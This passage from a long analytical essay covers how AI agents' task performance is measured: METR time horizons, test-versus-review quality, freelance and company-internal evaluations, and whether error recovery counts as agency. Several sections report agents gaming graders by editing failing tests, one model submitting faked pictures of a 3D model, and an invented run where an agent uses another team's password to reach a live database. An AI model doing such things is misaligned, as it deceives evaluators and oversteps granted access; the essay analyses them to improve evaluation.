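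ErnestScribbler also asked what would happen if the recorded times were systematically too high or too low by as much as one professional typically differs from another. Every horizon would then be off by a factor of 2.3, so an agent with a reported horizon of 10 hours might have a true horizon of about 4 or 23 hours.

The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. It is much steadier than the horizons themselves because it depends on their ratios. If every human time is double what it should be, every horizon is doubled too, and the relative growth from one model to the next stays the same. The doubling time changes only if the percentage error varies with task length.

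Suppose the recorded times are accurate for the shortest tasks but steadily more overstated for longer ones, until the longest tasks have recorded times twice their true times. Kwa points out that the tasks in the original suite span a factor of about 10,000, which is 13.3 doublings. The error would account for one of these, so the true doubling time would be about 8% longer than the measured one. But most current interest is in the recent range from one hour to 27 hours, which contains only 4.75 doublings. If the same twofold error built up within that range, the true doubling time would be 27% longer.

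Tom Cunningham raised roughly this worry inside METR. Because METR has timed people on so few of the long tasks, a consistent bias in its estimates could distort how much progress appears to have accelerated in 2025. ErnestScribbler describes another bias that could make progress look too slow. If METR gave the harder tasks to its strongest people, they would have finished them sooner than the people who did the easy tasks would have, and the long tasks would seem shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler has asked METR to release the data needed to test this.

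### The choice of curve

Improving an agent's results can shorten the horizon estimated from METR's curve. Barry changed every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks of less than 15 minutes to a success. The altered agent is at least as good as the real one on every task, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

The cause is the shape of the logistic curve, which predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, although real agents occasionally fail them. Accounting for these failures requires a shallower slope, so the curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. There are no tasks over 30 hours that could lower the far end of the curve. When Barry removed the failures on very short tasks, the slope became steeper. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, while the 50% horizon shrank.

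Barry then tried other reasonable curves, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Until March 2026, METR's software also mistakenly included a term that penalised steep slopes, and removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. These changes are large, but they mostly stay within the published confidence intervals, which are very wide.

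In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian questioned whether difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, as METR's formula assumes. They estimated the relationship from the data instead, using one flexible curve shared by all 26 models. When they predicted results on task families left out of the fitting, their method did better than a version of METR's on all twelve of their measures. The improvement was mostly for models of the GPT-4 generation, whose horizons lie in or near the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises with task length. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

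Their work therefore changes the latest horizons very little, but it changes how to interpret the growth. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's plot. There could be other flat or steep stretches among tasks that take days or weeks, which METR's formula would not reveal.

Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's trend may therefore be a reliable record of growing ability even where the conversion into hours and minutes is inaccurate.

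### Two meanings of "80%"

An 80% horizon of 48 minutes can mean that an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task picked at random from all 48-minute tasks, or that it has an 80% chance of completing a typical task of that length. The two meanings would be the same if all 48-minute tasks were equally hard.

An agent's average success rate on tasks of a given length can differ from its chance of passing a typical task of that length. Suppose that four fifths of the 48-minute tasks are fairly easy for the agent, which passes them 95% of the time, and the rest are hard, so it passes them only 20% of the time. Its average is $0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 80\%$, but its chance on a typical 48-minute task is 95%, and that chance falls to 80% only for longer tasks. Zhao reports that the statistician Jonas Moss fitted a model with this kind of variation in difficulty to METR's data in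 February 2026, and that the choice between the two measures changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

METR's fitted curve describes the average success rate over tasks. That average is the right figure for a company that sends an agent a stream of varied jobs and can't tell in advance which are hard. A programmer who knows that a task is ordinary can expect a higher chance of success.

Kwa concedes that the 80% horizon was "kind of an afterthought". Only two numbers describe each curve, so the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement, and it can even fall when a model improves on very hard tasks. Kwa recommends a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to support one. Nguyen and Fithian fitted one using METR's existing tasks by having all the models share a single curve.

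### What METR still defends

Kwa accepts much of the criticism and thinks many readers take the numbers too literally. The reported horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, but Kwa could not say whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Kwa sees little sense in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

Kwa stands by the long-run growth rate and the resulting forecast of when the horizon will reach one working month, or 167 hours. With a doubling every six or seven months, the forecast date was 2030. Errors in individual horizons have a limited effect on such a forecast. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon that is wrong by a factor of 2.3 shifts the date by a little over four months.

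The growth rate matters far more. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, they would reach 167 hours in less than ten months, before the end of 2027. But it isn't clear what such a horizon would mean. Most projects that take people months involve working with others, and Kwa notes that none of METR's tasks included any interaction with a person. To measure a three-year horizon, someone would have to decide whether the agent gets the guidance a manager would give an employee over three years, and the result would depend on that decision.

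### Success with and without recovery

METR's curve uses only the success or failure of each run. A run in which the agent wrote the right program on the first attempt counts the same as one in which it deleted the wrong file, noticed, restored it and finished an hour later.

Agents with different error and repair rates can therefore have the same horizon. In the simple model with recovery, an agent that makes an error on 1% of its steps and repairs none succeeds as often as one that makes an error on 10% and repairs nine out of ten.

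The harness may also account for some of an agent's success. METR changed its harness along with its tasks in January 2026, and tested five models on the old tasks with both versions of the harness. GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes with the old harness and 6.0 minutes with the new one, and METR found that the scores of GPT-4o and o3 differed between the two versions by more than chance would explain. The horizon therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and a pass mark doesn't show whether the model or the harness was responsible for recovering from a failed step.

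The rise from one hour to 27 hours could have come from fewer errors, better recovery or both. To find out, someone would have to mark the errors and repairs in successive models' traces on METR's tasks. On the desktop tasks that Duan and colleagues examined, both seem to have contributed, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about half as many errors per run as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and recovered from a larger share of them.

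## Whether a task marked complete was done properly

METR's time horizons depend on a program that checks whether each run succeeded. The program gives the same mark to work an employer could use immediately and work someone would have to redo. Studies of recovery have the same weakness when they count an agent as recovered if the whole task passes.

### Tests, reviewers, clients and model judges

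Most benchmarks use automatic tests. A software test runs part of a program on a known input and compares the output with the right answer. Tests are fast and apply the same standard to every agent, but they cover only what their author thought of and could write as a comparison.

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, describes a task to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text by counting visible characters, so that an emoji stored as several codes counts as one. The human programmer had written 26 tests, covering cases such as empty texts, negative positions and emoji with different skin tones. The agent's function also raised an error if any input was of the wrong type. The human's function doesn't do this, and none of the tests cover it. Someone who knows the project has to decide whether the extra checks are a sensible precaution or clutter.

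A human reviewer can make that kind of decision and also judge whether the instructions for users make sense. But reviewers are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. A reviewer who only reads a program can miss a fault that a test would quickly reveal.

A client's acceptance shows whether paid work was worth buying, but it doesn't establish that the work was done properly. Clients often hire a professional because they lack the skill themselves, so they may accept an attractive building plan with a beam in the wrong place. They may also accept mediocre work because the deadline is tomorrow.

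A language model can also act as the judge. It costs little more than a test and can assess text and images, but it may miss the same mistakes as the agent. The judge model that Hu and colleagues used was sometimes too strict, and model judges of freelance work have been far too lenient.

### Code that passes its tests and still can't be used

METR compared tests with human review on the same code. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 requested changes to two large open-source projects, 15 to the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three to the Python testing tool hypothesis. The projects' maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each change, and 1.3 hours on average. METR then ran tests that the human programmers had written for their own solutions and that the agent had never seen.

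The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR also reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand for five kinds of problem, and found that none could have been added to the project's official version without substantial extra work.

| Problem | In the 11 submissions that failed the tests | In the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Central function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
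| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults, such as brittle or unreadable code | 64% | 50% |

Every submission had at least three of the five kinds of problem. One of the four that passed the tests had a fault in its central function, which the human programmer's tests had missed. The other kinds of problem were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed. Only four submissions passed, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that passing the tests indicated little about anything they did not measure.

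The unmergeable code still had some value. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission mergeable, and 26 minutes if it had passed the tests, about a third of the time the maintainers had taken to do the work. METR calls these estimates very rough, and they did not come from the maintainers.

The 38% pass rate is consistent with METR's time horizon, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour and these tasks took people somewhat longer. So the tasks weren't unusually hard for the agent, judged by tests alone. The horizon for mergeable code would have been much shorter, but a sample with no successes isn't enough to calculate it. An agent that produced mergeable code 18% of the time would still have a 5% chance of failing all 15 tasks, so the true rate may not have been zero. METR thinks the gap between passing tests and producing mergeable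 code may help explain why AI tools had slowed down experienced developers in an earlier trial on the same projects.

Both projects are large and mature, with hundreds of contributors and strict rules on documentation and style. A programmer who needs a script for one afternoon can ignore most of those rules. METR used a plain harness and gave the agent one attempt, without a reviewer's comments. A person's first draft often needs changes too, so grading a sample of human first drafts on the same five points would make the result easier to interpret.

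Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, and newer models are far better programmers. Whether their code now passes review as often as it passes tests depends partly on how they were trained. Reinforcement learning with automatic tests rewards only what the tests measure, so documentation and readability may improve more slowly. METR saw the agent make decent but incomplete progress on these goals, and suggested that model judges might provide rewards for them if the judges turn out to be good enough.

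### Freelance projects and the reasonable client

The Remote Labor Index measures work against a client's standard. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and the data company Scale AI published it in October 2025. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that the index consists of 240 real projects from 358 verified freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis, and are worth more than $144,000 in total. Professionals needed a median of 11.5 hours per project and an average of 28.9.

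The agent gets the same written brief and client files as the freelancer and has to deliver finished work. Human raters compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Because the raters haven't paid for the work, they may be stricter or more lenient than the client who ordered it.

| Agent or model | Published | Automation rate |
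|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | by July 2026 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The November figures come from Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. If they cover all 240 projects, the best result rose from six acceptable deliveries to about 99 in 13 months.

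The rise up to July came partly from better models and partly from a better harness, to which the Center for AI Safety had added a second agent that played a demanding client. This critic opened the files, took screenshots, checked each point of the brief and sent the work back with a list of faults, until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. Agents often miss errors that produce no message, and the critic reported such errors to the agent doing the work. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because its tokens cost more. US export controls ended its test after 218 projects, but even if it had failed all the remaining ones, its rate would have been 14.6%, well above the next best.

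The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human raters with AI models. It adjusted the AI judges until they matched human ratings of older agents, then had them rate newer ones. The judges put the agents in roughly the right order, but overstated GPT-5.5's automation rate nearly threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to build a 3D model and submitted faked pictures of it. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. Judging such work properly requires operating professional software, which is hard for agents.

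According to 新智元, tasks that take people longer were not reliably harder for agents on this index, although longer programming tasks are. A time horizon calculated from the freelance projects would therefore mean little, because an agent that can do a 20-hour data analysis may fail at a three-hour animation.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

An employer has to build on finished work later, while a freelance client may never examine how it was made. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks that its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task.

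People at Epoch graded the results by hand against the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. A model can have a high average without fully completing any task, just as it can have high accuracy per step and still fail a long task.

The two leading models score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but they were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a model used as a judge or an agent that checks its own work before declaring it finished.

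Fable 5.2 therefore produced acceptable work on 41% of freelance projects and on none of Epoch's tasks. These results don't conflict, because the two evaluations applied different standards to different jobs. Epoch knows its own work well enough to notice when an analysis misses the point, but its sample is one small organisation, and its staff both set the standard and applied it.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

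AI companies can also watch what happens when their own researchers give work to agents. OpenAI published two reports on this in autumn 2026. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the later of the two, from 18 November, agents had become much more likely to finish such work alone. The figures below are OpenAI's estimates, which The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also reports:

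| Estimated time for a person | Finished without intervention, March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates vary widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

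These are real tasks set by people who wanted the results, but they are not a random sample. When researchers see agents fail at a certain job, they stop assigning it to them, and the success rate rises even if the agents have not improved. Suppose agents always succeed at 70% of routine tasks and 10% of awkward ones. If the routine share of the work rises from 22% to 60%, overall success rises from 23% to 46%, the same increase that OpenAI found for tasks of two to four hours. Sorting tasks by length doesn't prevent this, because a three-hour task can be routine or awkward.

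Task selection can also hide progress, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work, which lowers the success rate. OpenAI's earlier report, from 6 September, found that researchers delegated longer and more high-level work as the year went on, so the agents may have improved more than the success rate shows. OpenAI cautions that the mix of tasks may have changed. It could settle the matter by keeping a sample of the tasks from March and giving them to October's agents.

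That earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), also describes how the company decided whether a task had succeeded. Another AI agent classified the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can change a success rate a good deal. If 30 tasks in 100 succeed, 35 fail and 35 are unclear, the reported rate is 46%, but the true rate could be from 30% to 65%. OpenAI changed its method for the November report, so the figures from the two reports don't form a single series.

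The September report found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks during the previous six months. OpenAI sorts tasks by the time a person would need, but Kahn (2026), in the Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, takes the hours to be the time agents spent.

Help of this kind greatly changes what a success rate means. An agent that completes 60% of its tasks, but has help with 55% of those, completes only 27% of its tasks alone. A researcher who sits next to the agent anyway cares about the 60%, while a company that wants to leave agents running overnight needs the 27%. Not every intervention saves a task that would otherwise have failed. The person may have changed the assignment, answered a reasonable question or corrected a mistake that the agent would have found two steps later. Once someone has corrected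 a mistake, nobody can tell from that run whether the agent would have recovered by itself.

A rough calculation puts OpenAI's November figures on the same scale as METR's horizons. It treats 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in OpenAI's two groups and draws METR's type of curve through their success rates of 46% and 35%. The curve reaches 50% at a little over two hours. METR's best horizon on tasks with checkable answers, published in the same month, was 27 hours. The two figures are far from comparable, because OpenAI's includes older models and doesn't count a run as a success if there was any intervention. But a gap this wide is a reason for caution about reading 27 hours as the length of ordinary work that an agent can do unsupervised.

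Other companies use different measures. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, "leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, and Claude supplies some of the ratings. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's research from end to end, and that people remained involved even where agents were taking over some parts. This is compatible with OpenAI's figures, because agents can finish half their tasks without shortening a project much if most of the project's time is spent waiting for decisions or computing power.

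### Repairs, reward hacks and forbidden routes

A reviewer who looks only at the finished work can miss how the agent produced it. Suppose an agent has to make a program pass its tests, and one test fails because a data file is missing. The agent could make the test pass in three ways. It could rebuild the file from the project's documentation, which would be a repair. It could change the test so that it no longer needs the file, which would be a reward hack that leaves the program broken. Or it could get the program working by copying the file from a colleague's private folder, which it had no permission to open.

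In METR's comparison of tests and reviews, the agent sometimes found the human programmer's solution on GitHub, where both projects publish their code. METR excluded those runs. Whether this shortcut is acceptable depends on the purpose of the task. Finding an existing solution saves time in everyday work, but it invalidates a test of whether the agent can write the solution itself.

How an evaluator counts reward-hacked runs affects the agent's score. Suppose that in ten runs an agent passes four legitimately, fails four and passes two by a reward hack. Its success rate is 60% if the evaluator doesn't notice the hacks, 50% if the evaluator leaves out the two hacked runs, and 40% if they count as failures. Leaving them out makes sense when the test was faulty, for example because the answer was publicly available. Counting them as failures makes more sense when the agent had a fair chance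 to do the work but tampered with the grader instead.

Reward hacks also distort measurements of recovery. An agent that edits a failing test so that it passes has removed the obstacle itself, so a careless count would record a recovery. Training that rewards passing tests can strengthen this habit along with the habit of fixing the code. A later model could then have a higher recovery rate partly because it is better at passing tests without fixing the errors.

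Use of forbidden means is harder to detect, because even a perfect test of the result would not reveal it. The evaluator has to read the trace and know what the agent was allowed to do. Instructions usually permit some things, prohibit a few and leave most unmentioned, like the use of the key in the voice-message case. The evaluator should write down what was permitted before reading the trace, to avoid excusing a method because it worked.

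Reports of agents exceeding their instructions were common in 2026, and Kahn and EconoTimes describe several from OpenAI. Google's safety report assesses "specification gaming, cheating and overreach" together, and a single run can involve all of them. It is still better to measure them separately because they need different remedies. A better grader can catch an agent that cheats on the result, but preventing an agent from using somebody else's password to get the right result requires tighter access or clearer instructions.

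### One run scored on five points

Take an invented example. A company asks an agent to repair a program that imports customer addresses from spreadsheets. The agent may use a test copy of the customer database, but the copy won't open. After two failed attempts, it finds a password in another team's folder, connects to the live database instead and finishes the repair there. An evaluator could score the run like this:

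| Point | What the evaluator finds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Result | All 20 tests pass, and a new spreadsheet imports correctly | Pass |
| Quality | The code is sound but has no documentation | About 20 minutes of work left |
| Permitted means | The agent used another team's password to reach a database outside its assignment | Fail |
| Side effects | 40 duplicate customer records remain in the live database | Fail, but reversible |
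| Human help | A colleague answered one question about the date format | One intervention |

An ordinary benchmark would record only the first row and count the run as a success. OpenAI's measure of work done without intervention would not count it as a success, but only because of a harmless question about dates.

The evaluator needs different evidence for each row. Tests can establish the result, but a programmer has to read the code to judge its quality. The trace shows which password the agent used and when the colleague stepped in. To find the duplicates, the evaluator has to compare the live database before and after the run, and would have no reason to do so without first seeing in the trace that the agent had connected to it. The agent's own report is a poor substitute for this evidence, since duplicates went unreported in Li's experiments.

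Combining the five scores into one number would be a mistake. Half a point for the documentation and full marks for the result might give the run a respectable average, although the owner of the database would probably consider the password a reason to stop using the agent. For most purposes, a run should have to use only permitted means before anyone considers its other scores. Quality can be a matter of degree, because an employer can decide whether the result is worth 20 minutes of tidying up.

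The example also contains a recovery, since the test copy would not open and the agent later got past this without help. Duan and colleagues define recovery only by whether the error or obstruction is gone, so the run would raise the agent's recovery rate.

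## The argument that recovery is only search

The agent that repaired the address importer couldn't open the test database, so it looked for another way in. Some people see such behaviour as a sign of agency. Cognitive Notes' *how clawd was created* (2026), a short summary of Steinberger's story about the voice message, presents that incident as an example of "true autonomy". A sceptic would answer that a maze-solving program also tries another way whenever it reaches a wall, and nobody thinks it has agency.

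### The argument in steps

The sceptic's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A task defines a set of states, the steps that lead from one state to another, and the states that count as success.
2. An error can leave the agent at a dead end, a state with no useful next step.
3. The agent gets out by going back or trying another step, which any backtracking program does too.
4. Backtracking programs have no agency.
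5. Recovery is therefore no evidence of agency.

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) define these terms exactly in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, though they use them to study reasoning and draw no conclusion about agency. They define a problem as $(S, T, s_0, G)$, where $S$ is the set of states, $s_0$ the starting state and $G$ the set of goal states. The function $T(s', s)$ equals 1 if the solver can get from $s'$ to $s$ in one step, and 0 otherwise. A dead end is a non-goal state from which the solver can't reach any unvisited state in one step. A state can therefore become a dead end during the search, once the solver has visited every state it can reach from there in one step.

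The conclusion goes further than the premises allow. They show that a system can recover without having agency, so recovery doesn't prove agency, but evidence can fall short of proof. Let $A$ be the hypothesis that a system has agency, and $R$ the observation that it got past a certain obstacle. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(A \mid R)}{P(\neg A \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid A)}{P(R \mid \neg A)} \cdot \frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}.$$

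Recovery provides no evidence of agency only if systems without agency would get past a given obstacle just as often as systems with it, that is, if $P(R \mid A) = P(R \mid \neg A)$. That is plausible for a wall in a maze, but less obvious for an unlabelled audio file on somebody's computer, which a maze program couldn't handle. The sceptic can reply that a search program containing a language model could handle the file, and that it has no agency either. But the two sides disagree about whether such a program has agency, so the sceptic can't assume that it has none.

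### Problem spaces, backtracking and means-ends analysis

The classic account of search in AI comes from Newell and Simon's Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975). They say that stating a problem requires a test that recognises a solution and a generator that produces candidates. The generator works in a problem space, a set of structures that can represent the starting situation, the goal and everything in between. A move generator turns one situation in that space into another.

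In a simple maze, the entrance leads to a junction where the left passage ends at a wall and the right one leads to the exit. A backtracking program goes left, finds nowhere new to go, returns to the junction and goes right. It only has to store the path it is on and the places it has visited. If a maze has an exit that can be reached, the program will eventually find it.

Trying every path may take far too long in larger problems. Three choices at each of ten steps give 59,049 paths, and every further step triples the number. Newell and Simon therefore regard choosing well what to try next as the main task of intelligence. One technique for this is means-ends analysis, which their General Problem Solver used from about 1957. The program compared the current situation with the goal, picked out a difference, and chose a step that reduced it.

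Newell and Simon give the example of solving $AX + B = CX + D$, which means rewriting it in the form $X = E$. The program subtracts the unwanted $CX$ on the right from both sides, does the same with the unwanted $B$ on the left, and then divides by $A - C$. It makes no wrong moves, but they still count this as search because the program produces one candidate after another until one passes the test.

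### The voice message as a search

In these terms, Steinberger's prototype started from an unlabelled file and had to reach text:

| What the agent has | What separates it from text | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A file with no extension | The format is unknown | Read the header |
| Opus audio | The next program may not accept it | Convert it with ffmpeg |
| Converted audio | It is still sound | Try Whisper, which is not installed |
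| Converted audio | It is still sound | Send it to OpenAI with the key |
| Text | Nothing | Answer the question |

The attempt to use Whisper is a dead end, and the agent backs out and takes another branch. In one retelling, Steinberger says the agent avoided Whisper because the download would have been slow. If so, there was no dead end, and the run looks more like the algebra example. Both versions fit the description of the run as search.

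The search description fits partly because we drew up the table afterwards. We know which states mattered, so we can leave out the thousands of other files and programs on the machine and all the commands that would have achieved nothing. The agent had no such table. Saying that it searched this small space assumes that something had already narrowed the possibilities to five rows, which a backtracking program doesn't do.

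### Remembering what failed

One might try to separate an agent from a mere search program by whether it learns from failure. Suppose there are five equally likely routes to a goal and only one works. An agent that picks a route at random each time, without remembering what it has tried, succeeds within three tries with probability

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{4}{5}\right)^3 = 48.8\%.$$

If it never repeats a route, its chance is $3/5$, or 60%. After five tries the figures are 67% and 100%.

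This is a real advantage, but it makes the agent better at search without showing that it does anything more than search. The maze program already keeps a list of the places it has visited, and more sophisticated uses of failure are still search. Newell and Simon describe work on chess programs that trace a weakness back to the move that caused it, and then expect it in every line of play that follows from that move. Even if Duan and colleagues are right that agents reuse what they learned from one recovery when the same type of error recurs, the sceptic can call such an agent a good search program with a memory.

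*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, distinguishes sampling, which generates another independent attempt, from iteration, which uses feedback to refine the failed attempt. Six of the nine agents driven by a language model, including OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, only iterate.

### How language models search

Repeated sampling can solve surprisingly many problems even when no attempt draws on earlier ones. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct attempt a set of real software repairs. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each. With 250 independent attempts at each, it solved 56% at least once, more than the best single-attempt system of the time. The 56% is pass@k for 250 attempts, checked by the software projects' own tests. On mathematics problems without such a checker, going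 from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share answered correctly by the best of the usual methods for picking one answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Each of those attempts started afresh, so none of them recovered from an earlier failure. This result is useful to the sceptic because someone who saw only the first failure and the final success might credit the system with persistence, when a loop had only drawn more samples.

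Models can also learn to backtrack. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained very small models on two games, Sudoku and CountDown, in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target and there are 1,152 possible paths. One model learned from records of a program's search, including its wrong turns, and the other learned only from correct solutions. When tested with the same amount of computation, the first backtracked within a single long answer and the second produced many independent answers. Independent answers worked better on CountDown, and backtracking worked better on Sudoku.

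The backtracking model had copied the search program closely. On CountDown, it tended to make many mistakes on the same problems as the program, while the other model had found more efficient routes of its own. After further training by reinforcement learning, the backtracking model found effective strategies that were not in its original examples.

Models can also learn to backtrack without seeing examples of it. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a model that reasons in internal numerical states instead of words. At each step, they decoded which answer to a multiple-choice question the model favoured. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one answer and then moved away from it, usually from a tempting wrong answer to the right one. It spent less time exploring when the wrong answers were implausible.

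Language models, however, are not systematic searchers. Lu and colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles in which a program could check every step, and observed behavior they call wandering. One puzzle was to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8, which can be done with $8 \times (2 + 13 - 12)$. One model repeatedly tried $12 + 13 - 8 + 2$, which makes 19. In another case, a model cycled through the same two ideas about 90 times, until it had used up its budget.

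They also show why wandering can go unnoticed on easy tasks. Imagine a tree of two-way choices that is $d$ levels deep, with $m$ solutions at the bottom. At each choice, the model remembers to explore both branches with probability $q$ and otherwise overlooks one. Their formula for its chance of finding a solution is

$$p = 1 - \left(1 - q^{\,d-1}\right)^m.$$

With $q = 0.95$ and eight solutions, the chance is almost 100% at a depth of 10, 87% at a depth of 30 and 33% at a depth of 60. A benchmark of shallow problems would make this model look as good as a systematic one.

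Programs of a few lines can explore better than a large language model. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 and a short program 36 measurements each to find the highest point on a hidden curve, which had many moderate peaks and one narrow, higher peak. The program spread 80% of its measurements over the whole range and took the rest near the best point found so far. On average it reached 94% of the maximum, compared with 85% for GPT-5. When the task was to search a tree whose most promising-looking branches led to poor results, the program again reached 94%, compared with 58% for GPT-5.

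The models tended to commit early to a mediocre option. Splitting the same budget among several independent runs and keeping the best result helped, although JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that on these tasks splitting can't beat the best possible single run. It evidently helped because each new run started without the earlier runs' choices.

Some models newer than GPT-5 behave similarly. In *MNIST-PRO* (2026), agents move around an image of a handwritten digit, seeing only part of it at a time. In one setting, GPT-5.6-Terra made 61.4 moves on average, and 46.1% of them returned to places it had already visited. Gemini 3 models, by contrast, tended to stop before they had seen enough.

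These findings partly support the sceptic. A few lines of code with no plausible claim to agency can outperform GPT-5 at exploring, so skill at search is not a mark of agency. But the findings also make the third premise doubtful as a description of language models. These models often return to the same dead end, which a backtracking program never does. If they still get past obstacles on a real computer, it is probably because they guess well what to try, not because they search well.

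### What the word "only" leaves out

Newell and Simon would have accepted that recovery is search, but not that it is only search. They proposed as a law of their field that when systems such as computers and people solve problems, they exercise their intelligence by searching. On this view, describing an agent's recovery as search explains how its intelligence works and doesn't show that it has none. Their hypothesis is about intelligence, not agency, so it doesn't refute the sceptic, but it does show that the sceptic needs the further premise that nothing that works by search can have agency.

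That premise would be awkward, because human deliberation looks like search too. In Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes a person who starts from an end and works backward through the means of achieving it until reaching something they can do now. He compares this to the way a geometer analyses a construction, and says that all deliberation is investigation. If a step turns out to be impossible, for example because it requires money the person can't get, they give up the search. This is close to means-ends analysis, which the General Problem Solver used some 2,300 years later, and it includes dead ends.

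If people deliberate by searching and have agency, then the fact that an AI agent searches can't show that it lacks agency. The sceptic can reply that human agency lies in something else, such as caring about the end in the first place. That is a reasonable position, but it doesn't rest on the search argument. At most, the sceptic can still make the weaker claim that recovery alone doesn't show whether an AI agent has agency.

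A separate objection is to the first premise, that the task defines the list of possible steps. This is true in a maze, where the program can check which passages are open at each junction, but an agent at a command line gets no such list. A keyboard has 95 printable characters, so there are about $10^{99}$ different lines of 50 characters, almost all of them useless. A backtracking program that tried them in turn would not reach a working ffmpeg command in any practical amount of time. The language model has to propose a few sensible commands before the program can backtrack among them.

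In 1975 Newell and Simon called the question of how a system constructs a suitable problem space and move generator "still very much on the frontier". They also observed that chess grandmasters seldom consider more than a hundred branches, far fewer than the programs of the time, because they recognise promising moves. They estimated that master-level play requires about 50,000 stored patterns. Because knowledge reduces the need for search, they concluded that the amount of search doesn't measure the amount of intelligence. In the voice message example, the agent took at most one wrong step. It succeeded mostly because it knew what an Opus header looks like and what ffmpeg and curl can do.

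### Where the options came from

The sceptic can reasonably reply that training supplied the missing list. The model had processed many examples of format conversion and of requests to OpenAI, so its "proposals" were entries in a very long list that people had unintentionally written.

Some agents appear to work this way. *Align While Search* (2025) describes an agent that learned from expert demonstrations to find objects in simulated homes. When it was tested in homes with similar rooms but the objects in different places, it visited the rooms in an order it had learned in training in 84.5% of searches. Qin and colleagues' backtracking model also copied the habits of the program that produced its examples, at least until it was trained with reinforcement learning.

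But the origin of an option doesn't show how a system uses it. The plumber and the chess master with 50,000 patterns also learned from other people, and we usually still think the plumber is acting when fixing a pipe. It matters more whether the system selects and combines what it learned to suit the case or replays a fixed sequence. The agent in the simulated homes mostly replayed. The prototype in Marrakesh seems to have combined familiar steps to suit its case, although the training data may have contained a similar chain.

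### Does the failure guide the next attempt?

Experiments alone can't settle what counts as agency, but they can show how far recovery goes beyond blind trial and error. One approach is to compare an agent that is given information about its failure with one that restarts from scratch, using the same amount of compute for each. If restarting works just as well, the first agent benefited only from having another attempt.

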